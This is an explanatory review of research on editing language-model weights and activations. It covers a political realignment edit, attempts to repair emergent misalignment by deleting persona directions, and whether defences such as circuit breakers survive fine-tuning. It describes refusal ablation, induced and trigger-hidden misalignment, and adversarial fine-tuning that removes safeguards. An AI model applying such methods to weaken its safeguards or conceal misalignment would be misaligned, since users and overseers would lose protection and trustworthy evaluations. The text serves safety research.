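The most ambitious use of this kind of edit so far is to change a model's values. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, in partnership with Imperial College London, modified two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B. They first changed how the models answer political questions, which produced the Snowdon models. Much longer training, focused on law, tax and journalism, then produced the Thomson models.

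Chen and colleagues use "misalignment rate" narrowly, for evasiveness about politics rather than emergent misalignment or a willingness to help with crime. In their description of the small Snowdon model on the website of FriendliAI, a hosting company, the developers define the problem as refusing, denying documented facts or deflecting on politically sensitive subjects when the model openly discusses comparable subjects elsewhere. The researchers estimated the direction for this behaviour from prompts about 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations, and a matching set of neutral prompts.

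Some of the unwanted answers are refusals, so this repair is similar to abliteration. A deployer who deletes the direction for political refusals may delete safety refusals too. According to the description FriendliAI hosts, plain ablation cut the small model's refusal rate for unsafe requests from 98.5% to 73.2%, while the finished Snowdon model still refused 97.8%.

### Choosing where to write the correction

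The edit in Snowdon removes the unwanted component in a different way from plain ablation. Both have the form

W' = W + b(vᵀW), with vᵀb = −λ

where λ is the fraction of the component to remove and b is the direction in which the correction changes the layer's output. Plain ablation sets b = −λv, so it changes the output only along v. Many other choices of b remove the same fraction while also moving the output in directions perpendicular to v. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to limit the damage to everything else the model does.

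To do so, they estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each entry of a layer's output. Their measure is Fisher information. For entry i, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability of a predicted token as that entry changes. A high value means that a small change to the entry alters the predictions a lot. Let hᵢ be this value plus a small constant, which prevents division by nearly zero. The correction is then

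bᵢ = −λ(vᵢ/hᵢ) / Σⱼ(vⱼ²/hⱼ)

Dividing by hᵢ shifts the correction towards the less sensitive entries, and the denominator keeps the fraction removed at exactly λ. Among all corrections that remove this fraction, this one has the smallest weighted sum Σhᵢbᵢ², which estimates how much the correction disturbs the model's predictions. If every entry is equally sensitive, the formula gives plain ablation.

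Suppose the second entry in the toy model is 16 times as sensitive as the first. Plain ablation removes the whole component along v from (5, 5) by changing the entries by −4.2 and −5.6. The Fisher-routed edit also removes it, and it changes the entries by −10.5 and about −0.9. This edit is larger overall, but its estimated disturbance is about three quarters smaller because most of the change falls on the less sensitive entry.

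Chen and colleagues then ran 201 trials with each method, varying the direction, location and strength of the edit. They measured drift from the original model by KL divergence, which is zero when the two models' next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. At equal misalignment rates, the Fisher-routed edits caused 51% to 80% less drift.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The search for Fisher-routed edits minimised drift over several tokens and a broad set of prompts, which is the same measure used in the comparison. The search for plain edits had minimised drift on a single token over fewer prompts. Chen and colleagues recalculated the drift of the plain edits on the broader measure but did not repeat the search. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the better search target rather than the Fisher routing.

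### How much of the change belongs to the edit

After the edit, Chen and colleagues trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make a model favour the better one, in this case the answer that followed a written statement of values called the Public AI Constitution. The two steps together raised both models' realignment scores by roughly 75 points out of 100. General ability changed by no more than a point, and refusal of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 points. The developers credit the edit with most of the realignment and the preference training with correcting what remained, but the 75-point gain combines the effects of both. The preference training may also explain part of the difference between 73.2% and 97.8% refusal, because the researchers compared the finished Snowdon models with versions that had undergone only plain ablation.

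The realignment score comes from Perspective Bench, a set of 80 prompts on contested geopolitical topics. Five language models judge the political lean of each answer. Chen and colleagues also ran broader tests at each stage. The table gives the results with the models' reasoning switched on. The safety suite contains 11,167 cases and covers harmful requests, misinformation and privacy.

| Test | Original Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
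|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality, large model | 51.5% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| Political neutrality, small model | 78.5% | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Safety suite passed, large model | 95.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% |
| Safety suite passed, small model | 89.2% | 87.7% | 89.1% |

The 0.8-point drop in refusals understates the harm to the large model. Its pass rate on the wider safety suite fell by 17 points, and on the cases about harmful content and misuse it fell from 93.4% to 74.8%. The small model lost only 1.5 points overall. Chen and colleagues did not check the suite's automated judge against human labels, but a drop this large in one model is a reason not to rely on a single refusal test. The results do not show whether the edit or the preference training caused the drop.

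The gain in political neutrality survived a great deal of later training. To turn Snowdon into Thomson, Chen and colleagues trained it on 200 billion tokens of text, then used more preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and neutrality rose further. But this is not a clean test of whether the edit lasts, because the later training also rewarded answers that followed the constitution. After the training on text, the researchers also averaged the new weights with the earlier ones, which could have restored some of what the training had undone. A clean test would apply the edit alone, fine-tune the model on unrelated material, and then measure its political answers again.

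The large model's safety score recovered over the same period. But the later preference training included safety examples, so a deployer should not expect the score to recover on its own.

### Whose repair is it?

Few people would object to an edit that makes a model refuse to help with violent crime, but an edit to its political answers is more contentious. If a model denies a documented event, a deployer can check its answer against the evidence. But to get a balanced account of a territorial dispute, someone must decide which views to include and how much weight to give each.

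Chen and colleagues used the Public AI Constitution as their standard instead of a company's own statement of values. The constitution, which anyone may comment on or adapt, draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They describe full adherence to the constitution as an aspiration. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page credits the constitution to 14 people, including the leader of the Thomson project, and lists Perspective Bench as the lab's own work. The standard, the edit and the main test of the edit's success therefore come from the same group. Outsiders can dispute the standard because it is public, but the evaluation is still not independent.

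Whether the edit seems to improve or damage the model's political answers depends on which of the group's own tests is used. The large Snowdon model scored 34 points higher than the original on political neutrality, but its pass rate on the safety suite's 450 political cases fell from 97.8% to 72.4%.

An unedited model still has values that its developer chose, so leaving it alone does not avoid the problem. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, leading developers design their systems around the views of "a handful of employees", through opaque internal processes. LawAI, a research institute, notes that employees write most of the constitutions that companies publish for their models, with some outside consultation. It adds that many US state governments have considered or passed laws about the values and biases of AI.

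The mathematics is the same for all of these parties. The method needs one set of prompts that brings out an unwanted behaviour and another that does not, and the person making the edit decides what is unwanted. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) describes a related method, which subtracts the weight changes of one small fine-tune from those of another with the opposite aim. That method both reduced sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and induced misalignment. A government could try the Snowdon procedure to make a model deflect questions about the government's record, with candid answers as the behaviour to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test that use, so it is unclear whether it would work as well. A high realignment score shows only that a model moved towards the standard its makers followed, so someone who downloads the model still needs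 to know what that standard was and which behaviour they removed.

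## Can deleting a direction repair a model that fine-tuning has made misaligned?

Deleting a direction can reduce the misalignment that bad fine-tuning causes, but in most experiments a substantial part remains. In the most detailed study so far, deleting a small set of directions during fine-tuning prevented the damage completely, but deleting the same set afterwards removed only about a third of it. Three attempts to write a repair into the weights failed. Deployers often get a model only after somebody else has trained it, so they can't delete the directions during fine-tuning.

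### How narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. As Nadaf (2026) summarises in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the cause seems to be what the code implies about its author, more than the code itself.

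Most later studies use a version of the same scoring method. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps garbled text out of the count. Because the studies use different questions and judges, misalignment rates are comparable only within a study.

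OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced the effect to a persona that the model had already learned. Using a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o, the researchers found a feature that became more active after the model was trained on incorrect answers. In ordinary text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), adds that the jailbreak prompts that affected this feature most were those that gave the assistant a different character.

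Adding this feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions reduced their misalignment. OpenAI almost completely suppressed misalignment this way in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained to give bad legal information.

### Finding the directions before the damage

If the persona exists before the bad fine-tuning, a researcher should be able to find it in an undamaged model. Nadaf tried this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model write a response under a neutral system prompt, then fed that response back to it twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations had to come from the system prompts.

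Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, he kept the four perpendicular directions that captured most of the differences, whereas a difference in means would have given only one. Deleting the subspace that these four directions span means removing the component along each of them.

The four domains produced similar subspaces. Their average overlap was 0.513 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. To test whether the directions captured only a reckless style of writing, Nadaf extracted directions for style in the same way. About 82% of the shared persona structure lay outside those style directions.

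For the behavioural experiments, he extracted a four-direction subspace at each of three layers and saved it before any misaligned model existed, so the subspaces cannot simply describe a model that was already misaligned.

### Prevention works better than repair

Nadaf then used the subspace in four ways. The comparisons used random directions, except in the last row, where the comparison was ordinary fine-tuning.

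| Intervention | Effect on misalignment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the subspace throughout the bad fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add the subspace to the original model at inference | 0.0% → up to 45.4% | no misalignment |
| Delete the subspace at inference from a misaligned model | removes 36.0% of it | removes none |
| Stop weight updates along the subspace during the fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% |

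In the prevention experiment, the model gave no misaligned answers on any of 83 groups of questions, and its coherence improved. The random subspace had the same number of directions at the same layers, so deleting four arbitrary directions is not enough to prevent misalignment. But Nadaf did not match the two subspaces for how much of the model's activity they carried, and a random subspace that carried more might have had some effect.

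The persona subspace also overlapped with a direction for the model's normal assistant character, so deleting the subspace might have worked by disrupting that character. Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

Adding the subspace to the undamaged model made it more misaligned as the dose increased. At the highest dose that kept the text coherent, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions. Someone with the weights could therefore make the model broadly misaligned without training it on bad data.

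The repair was much weaker, with deletion of the subspace at inference removing 36.0% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%). A cut of that size would bring a rate of 27.7% down to about 18%, which is still too high for a deployer to release the model. The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to form, but it carries only part of the misalignment once the model has learned it. Nadaf could not tell whether the rest is carried elsewhere in the model or whether deletion at inference is simply a weaker operation.

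Blocking weight updates along the subspace had no effect, even though deleting the subspace from the activations had worked perfectly. Nadaf interprets this to mean that the model reads its persona from these directions, but fine-tuning changes the persona through weight updates in other directions. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they are not exactly comparable.

### The lost skill

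Preventing misalignment by deleting the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. On a scale of how well it had learned that behaviour, the model scored 0.902 without intervention and 0.000 with the subspace deleted.

After the deletion, the model completely lost its ability to give reckless advice, but it is unclear why. The deletion may have removed a tendency towards misalignment, or the model's ability to portray any bad character, which a novelist or a security trainer might want. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish between these explanations. The score for this ability also came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made all the answers look better would have lowered it.

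Deleting a direction can reduce misalignment without removing the behavior learned in fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) deleted a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, then tested the model without the deletion. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code about as often, at 8.0% compared with 10.4% for the random direction. The reduction in misalignment held across three training runs. Insecure code may be easier to separate from a bad character than reckless advice is, because the code contains no statement of harmful intent.

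### Removed or only suppressed?

A deployer who receives an already misaligned model cannot change its training. She would want an embedded edit, so that the repair is part of the weights. Nadaf tried three edits of this kind.

One edit was meant to delete the model's standing tendency towards misalignment but keep its ability to portray a bad character on request. It reduced the ability more than the tendency, although the difference was within the margin of error. Another edit subtracted the part of the bad fine-tuning's weight changes that lay along the persona subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.

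The last edit, the closest to abliteration, deleted the subspace from matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf used it to ask whether an edit had removed the misalignment or only suppressed it, which an ordinary behavioural test can miss. A model might stop producing the internal signal for a bad persona while its later layers still respond to that signal. It would then behave well until something supplied the signal again.

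He first injected the subspace into the edited model in increasing doses and measured how much more likely a misaligned answer became, compared with an aligned answer of similar length. Misalignment began to return at the same dose as in the unedited model, and the response was about 21% steeper. If the edit had removed the tendency, the dose needed should have been larger and the response weaker. He then extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, and about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. By both measures, the edit had at most suppressed the misalignment.

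The injection half of this test is very strict. Deleting a direction from the matrices that write it does not change how later layers read it, so injecting the direction puts back what the edit removed. An edited model might fail this half and still behave well on every ordinary prompt. The strictness seems fair for open weights, since anyone with a copy can inject the direction.

The second half is harder to dismiss because it involves no injection. Nadaf's directions came separately from three layers, so abliteration is not guaranteed to match deletion at inference here, and the model may have been able to write the directions back.

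A prompt can also bring back suppressed misalignment, without any access to the activations. When Nadaf put a trigger in the prompt, the edited model's preference for misaligned answers rose above the level he had set as a sign of relapse, though he tried this at only one strength. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) found a similar problem with three common interventions, none of which deletes a direction. The interventions reduced or eliminated misalignment on the usual tests, but it could reappear when the prompt contained cues from the bad training data. A repaired model that passes standard tests may therefore still be misaligned on prompts those tests don't include.

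One independent researcher found these failures in one model, and the evidence for them is indirect. Nadaf measured the edits by the probabilities of prepared answers and did not have a judge score what the edited models wrote. Emergent misalignment was also weak in some of his fine-tunes. Models he trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational framing, which is the reverse of the original finding.

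### Repairs with single features

Other researchers have had more success after training by subtracting a direction instead of deleting it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that differed between these models and versions trained on good answers from the same domains, then steered about 30 candidate features per model.

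The table shows misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B after they turned down one feature at a time. The names describe the text that activates each feature.

| Feature turned down | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Ends-justify-means strategy | 4.2% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Role-play personas | 4.6% | 13.8% | 18.3% |
| Jailbreaks with a set opening phrase | 10.4% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
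| Jailbreaks with an amoral persona | 3.8% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 4.2% | 5.0% | 11.7% |

Four of the five features nearly repaired the medical model, but only the sarcasm feature worked well on the legal one. No feature brought the security model below 11%. A deployer who did not know what data had damaged her model would have trouble choosing a feature, and testing her choice only on a medically damaged model would make her too optimistic.

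In the same Qwen model, strengthening a feature for safety warnings that the bad training had weakened also reduced medical misalignment, to 2.5%. Of these repairs, this one is the most similar to the refusal injection of Abu Shairah and colleagues, because it strengthens a safeguard instead of weakening a fault. Vetter and colleagues give the starting rate here as 20.7%, lower than the 25.4% in the table, so the exact size of the medical repairs is uncertain.

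All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several strengths for each feature and reported the best result, using 240 answers to eight questions. They also steered 50 random features in each of three models and found that these almost never caused misalignment, but they did not run the same comparison for repair.

Subtraction may have done better than Nadaf's deletion because it can push the component below zero and move the model away from the persona. The studies used different models and training data, so this is only a possible explanation.

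### A direction that causes misalignment may not cure it

Vetter and colleagues found that a direction that makes a healthy model misaligned cannot always repair a damaged one, which makes the symmetry less useful. In Gemma 2 9B, two features each induced misalignment in about 35% of answers. Turning down the one that responds to grand declarations of power brought misalignment below 1% in all three damaged models, but turning down the other, which responds to moralising about gender roles, only reduced legal misalignment from 16.7% to 14.6%.

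Drake and Eberstadt found a similar split in a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice. They estimated a direction from that model's own misaligned and aligned answers, and deleting it at inference reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Deleting a random direction, or one estimated from a model trained on insecure code, had almost no effect. They also built a persona direction from the undamaged model. Adding it caused misalignment in every model they tried, but deleting it from the damaged model did not help.

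Inducing misalignment seems comparatively easy. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts. Adding this average difference to the original model's activations made that model give harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. On both benchmarks, the steered model gave harmful answers more often overall than the fine-tuned model did, and its answers contained less stray code. At high steering strengths, the effect reversed as the text broke down.

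The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so part of this result may reflect a loss of refusal rather than a change of character. Even so, steering spread the damage from a narrow task at least as widely as fine-tuning did. An attacker can use any direction that does this, while a deployer must find one that matches what went wrong in her model.

### Steering away can backfire

One result seems to contradict the success of deletion during training. Nadaf cites a case in which steering away from the persona direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The figures come from a single run in which Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction throughout.

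The revised paper repeats the experiment with three runs at each of two model sizes. Subtracting the direction raised average misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Subtracting a random direction of the same size did not raise it in any run. The backfire is therefore real in these models, although in the larger one it is much smaller than the quotable figure suggests.

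Drake and Eberstadt think training compensates for the subtraction. For example, if the training data favour a component of 5 along the persona direction and steering subtracts 2, the model can still fit the data by learning to produce 7. It then keeps producing 7 after the steering stops.

Deletion gives the model no incentive to write more along the direction, because the component is set to zero however much the model writes. This may be why Nadaf's deletion prevented misalignment while subtraction made it worse. Deletion may not always be safe, though, because training might find another direction that has the same effect. Nadaf cites work by another group in which a penalty on a trait's direction failed for that reason. His own deletion still prevented misalignment after a second pass through the data.

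### Why is this harder than removing refusal?

Abliteration often removes most refusals by deleting one direction, but the equivalent repair for emergent misalignment is much less effective. There are three main explanations for this difference, and they could all be partly right.

Nadaf may have edited the wrong weights. His directions describe how the model reads a persona, but he used the same directions to edit the matrices that write to the residual stream. By his own account, the edits overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than chance would predict. The changes made by bad fine-tuning were about a hundred times more concentrated in a different set of weight directions. Restricting changes to those directions during training reduced misalignment only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%, and he never edited them after training. Poor targeting is the best explanation for his three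 failures, so they are weak evidence on whether a better-targeted weight edit could work.

It does not explain why deletion at inference left most of the misalignment in place, because that deletion acts directly on the activations. Some of the misalignment may have remained because the directions were imprecise. Nadaf took his from an undamaged model, and Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that a damaged model's own direction is a better target. But deleting even that direction left almost half of the misalignment in place.

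Another possibility is that misalignment reaches the model's answers by several routes. This would explain why different features repair different models in Vetter and colleagues' work. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found that the misalignment directions from different datasets were specific to their domains, and concluded that there was no single "evilness" vector. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from four kinds of bad data and found overlaps of only 0.03 to 0.27 after correcting for the general tendency of activations to point the same way. The correction reduced the overlap between the finance and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Some earlier reports of a single shared direction may therefore have overstated how similar the directions are.

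Different kinds of bad training still produce misalignment partly through the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

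| Training data | Before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These effects are large given that five heads are a tiny part of the model, but the test used only nine prompts. More than half of the misalignment in the medical model remained, and at least a tenth of the answers were still misaligned in the other two models. The method also requires running the original model alongside the misaligned one, and a deployer who has the original could just use that.

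The remaining explanation is that fine-tuning spreads the misalignment across many weights, so no small edit can reach all of it. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on the model in which they had trained every weight on bad medical advice. They broke the total weight change into components, put back only the largest, and then added more. Misalignment returned gradually, which suggests that no small part of the change was responsible. They found a different pattern when they trained on insecure code using low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and needs less computing. Those weight changes lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict. How widely the damage spreads may therefore depend on who did the fine-tuning and how much computing power they had.

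Costa and Vicente argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that when fine-tuning misaligns a model, it damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If so, there may be no unwanted persona to delete, and a repair would have to restore that ability.

The evidence suggests that repairs at inference are incomplete because misalignment acts through several routes, and that Nadaf's embedded edits failed because the weights were poorly chosen. An edit that removes two thirds of the target behaviour is also enough to help an attacker who wants fewer refusals, but not enough for a deployer to trust a misaligned model.

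More training may work better for the deployer than any of these edits. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, after which its measured misalignment was 0%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that further training on good answers could leave misalignment hidden behind a trigger. To check for that, the deployer would need prompts that resemble the original bad data, and she may not know what those data were if someone else trained the model.

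## Do representation-level edits and defences survive further fine-tuning?

An embedded edit usually stays in the weights through further training, but the behaviour it produced can disappear. In the most direct study of this question, ordinary training restored many of the refusals that an edit had removed, while leaving the edit almost intact. Researchers have also tried to train protection into a model's activations. One such defence reduces the damage from well-meant fine-tuning, but independent tests have found none that withstands someone determined to remove it.

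### Ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning, such as a law firm training a downloaded model on contracts, is not meant to change how the model answers harmful requests, though it may do so by accident. In adversarial fine-tuning, a misuser chooses the data and settings to remove the model's refusals. If one attempt fails, he can start again from the original download.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, similarly distinguish an average-case safety problem from a worst-case security problem. They call a safeguard durable if it is impossible, or significantly harder, to remove by changing the weights. They compare security claims to the rating of a safe, which may certify only that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard that survives the law firm's training is useful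 even if the misuser can defeat it, but its developer should claim only the protection that the tests support.

### How much of an edit's effect does ordinary training undo?

Glass and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They embedded two edits separately in each model. One was refusal ablation, which was complete in the three Llama models and partial in the other two, where its strength varied by layer. The other amplified a direction for brevity, which shortened answers.

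Glass and colleagues then trained each edited model in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples covered general tasks, and they estimate that about 0.1% of the examples (roughly 260 of 262,000) were refusals. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and a separate reward model scored them. This training included no example refusals, but the reward model gave harmful answers low scores. Both therefore slightly discouraged compliance with harmful requests.

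Glass and colleagues measured refusals on 100 harmful requests and calculated how much of the edit's effect was left:

preservation = (refusal rate before the edit − refusal rate after later training) / (refusal rate before the edit − refusal rate after the edit)

A score of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the model refuses as often as it did before the edit. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the requests before the edit, 1% after it, and 51% after supervised training. Its score is (96 − 51) / (96 − 1) = 0.47, so just under half of the effect survived.

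| Model | Refusals before the edit | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Preservation, supervised | Preservation, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
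| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.98 |

On average, refusal ablation lost 69% of its effect under supervised training and 2% under reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so this does not show that reinforcement learning generally weakens the edit less.

Supervised training probably didn't wipe out the edit's effect on SOLAR completely, although the model's score suggests it did. Glass and colleagues also trained unedited copies of the models, and the same training raised refusals in the unedited SOLAR from 60% to 79%. The edited copy ended at 62%, 17 points below what it might have reached without the edit. In the other four models, training the unedited copies changed refusals by no more than three points.

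The brevity edit lasted better. It cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and its average preservation was 0.73 after supervised training and 1.03 after reinforcement learning. A score above 1 means answers became even shorter. The supervised data contained refusals but little that encouraged long answers, so Glass and colleagues think an edit loses more of its effect when later training works against it.

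That explanation is plausible, but the study does not establish it. Glass and colleagues did not test whether a larger share of refusals in the data did more damage. SOLAR also lost all of its brevity under supervised training, even though the data supposedly did little to counteract it. It is hard to tell why, because they did not report how the same training changed the length of the unedited SOLAR's answers.

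### Behaviour can return while the edit stays

The obvious explanation for the returning refusals would be that training had reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this by comparing the change E that the edit made to the weights with the change U that later training made to the same weights:

reversal = −(U·E) / |E|²

Suppose an edit lowers one weight by 3 and another by 4. If training then raises them by 3 and 4, it reverses the edit completely and the formula gives 1. If training instead raises the first by 4 and lowers the second by 3, the total change is the same size, but the formula gives 0.

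Across all 20 trained models, the reversal averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. A separate measure was how strongly the edited layers write along the edited direction. Supervised training restored about 1% of the strength that refusal ablation had removed, although it restored 69% of the behaviour. Across all runs, recovery of the direction did not correlate significantly with recovery of the behaviour.

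Training changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one. But in the models with complete ablation, the new pattern of weights was almost perpendicular to the old one, so the layers now wrote along that direction in response to different internal signals.

Fine-tuning reversed little of the edit partly because it usually changes weights only slightly. Here, the whole supervised change along the refusal direction was about 2% of the original weights' component in that direction. Even if all of that change had restored the original weights, it would have undone only a few percent of the edit. It is therefore more surprising that such small changes brought back so many refusals than that the edit survived.

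The refusals must have returned through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Refusal can involve several directions, so training may have strengthened some that the edit did not remove. Training may also have changed how other parts of the model read the residual stream, which the measurements would not have detected because they covered only the edited matrices. Glass and colleagues suspect that deleting the original direction again would not remove the refusals, but they did not try it. They also did not test whether a misuser could estimate a new direction from the retrained model and delete that instead.

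Inspecting the weights is therefore not enough to certify how a model behaves. An auditor with a record of the edit would find it more than 99% intact in all 20 models, including those that had started refusing again. The only way to find out whether the edit still works is to give the model harmful requests and count its refusals, which Glass and colleagues recommend doing after any further training.

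### Would a protective edit last?

The refusal edit in this study removed a safeguard, so any lesson for edits that strengthen one is an inference. The models had originally learned to refuse, so a few hundred examples may have been enough to restore that behaviour. The study did not measure how long a deployer's edit to strengthen refusal would last under further fine-tuning.

Ordinary training data consist mostly of helpful answers, so fine-tuning on them might teach a model to comply and weaken an edit that makes it refuse. But these data also contain few harmful requests, so the training might hardly affect how the model answers them. The brevity edit is the closer comparison in form because it amplifies a direction, but answer length is a matter of style and may not behave like a safeguard. The Snowdon edit does not settle the question either, because its later training rewarded the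 same political behaviour.

Someone who has edited a model to stop it refusing can leave refusals out of any later training and repeat the edit if the model starts refusing again, but a deployer can only ask other people to test their copies.

### Circuit breakers

A deployer might hope that protection spread across many weights will last longer than a simple edit. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to change its own activations when it begins to produce harmful text. Circuit breakers are meant to stop the model from using the activations that a harmful answer needs, even if a jailbreak gets past its refusals.

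The training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original. If h is the original's activation and h' is the new model's activation on the same text, training minimises two quantities:

on harmful text: max(0, cosine similarity of h and h')

on harmless text: |h' − h|

The first quantity rewards moving harmful activations away from the originals only until the two are perpendicular. In the toy model, the activation for the harmful request might move from (5, 5) to (5, −5). The new activation no longer leads later layers to the harmful answer, and the model produces incoherent text or a refusal instead. The second quantity keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to their original values.

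Zou and colleagues designed this defence to resist jailbreaks, including ones that interfere with the activations directly. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%. One of these attacks altered the refusal directions in the model's activations, much as the edits behind abliteration do, and its success rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. Scores for general ability hardly changed, although refusals in a test of over-caution rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reported a 100% success rate with an improved attack on the numerical form of the input, so the original results may have been too optimistic even for attacks that don't involve training.

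None of the ten tests involved fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) ran five adversarial fine-tuning attacks in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Afterwards, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and 72.5% against the same model with only its normal refusal training. The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table, so the gap between the two models may not mean much, but circuit breakers clearly gave no lasting protection against these attacks.

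Several researchers, including Zou and Phan, worked on both papers. They had little reason to make circuit breakers look bad, though in the later paper they were also promoting a new defence that trains the model against simulated attacks.

This failure is unsurprising because circuit-breaker training rewards the model for rerouting harmful activations, but not for continuing to do so after someone changes the weights. A misuser can undo the rerouting by training the model on harmful answers, which rewards whatever activations produce them.

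### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed the defence in *Representation Noising* to resist adversarial fine-tuning. Safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place, so they tried to remove the information that harmful answers depend on. An attacker would then have to teach it to the model again.

Their training minimises a sum with three parts:

loss = error on harmless text + α × (distance between harmful activations and random noise) − β × (error on harmful text)

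The first term preserves the model's ordinary ability. The second makes the activations on harmful text look like random noise, and the third, because of its minus sign, makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. α and β set how much each term counts.

The defence looked strong in the original results. Rosati and colleagues ran six attacks of different strengths on Llama-2-7B, each of which trained the model on harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended one scored between 0.08 and 0.13. A model given extra examples of refusals instead of the defence scored 0.74 to 0.76, so the examples offered no protection. The defended model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the undefended one.

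The defence depended on changing layers throughout the model. When Rosati and colleagues kept the earliest layers fixed while building the defence, the attacked model scored about 0.73, similar to a model with no defence.

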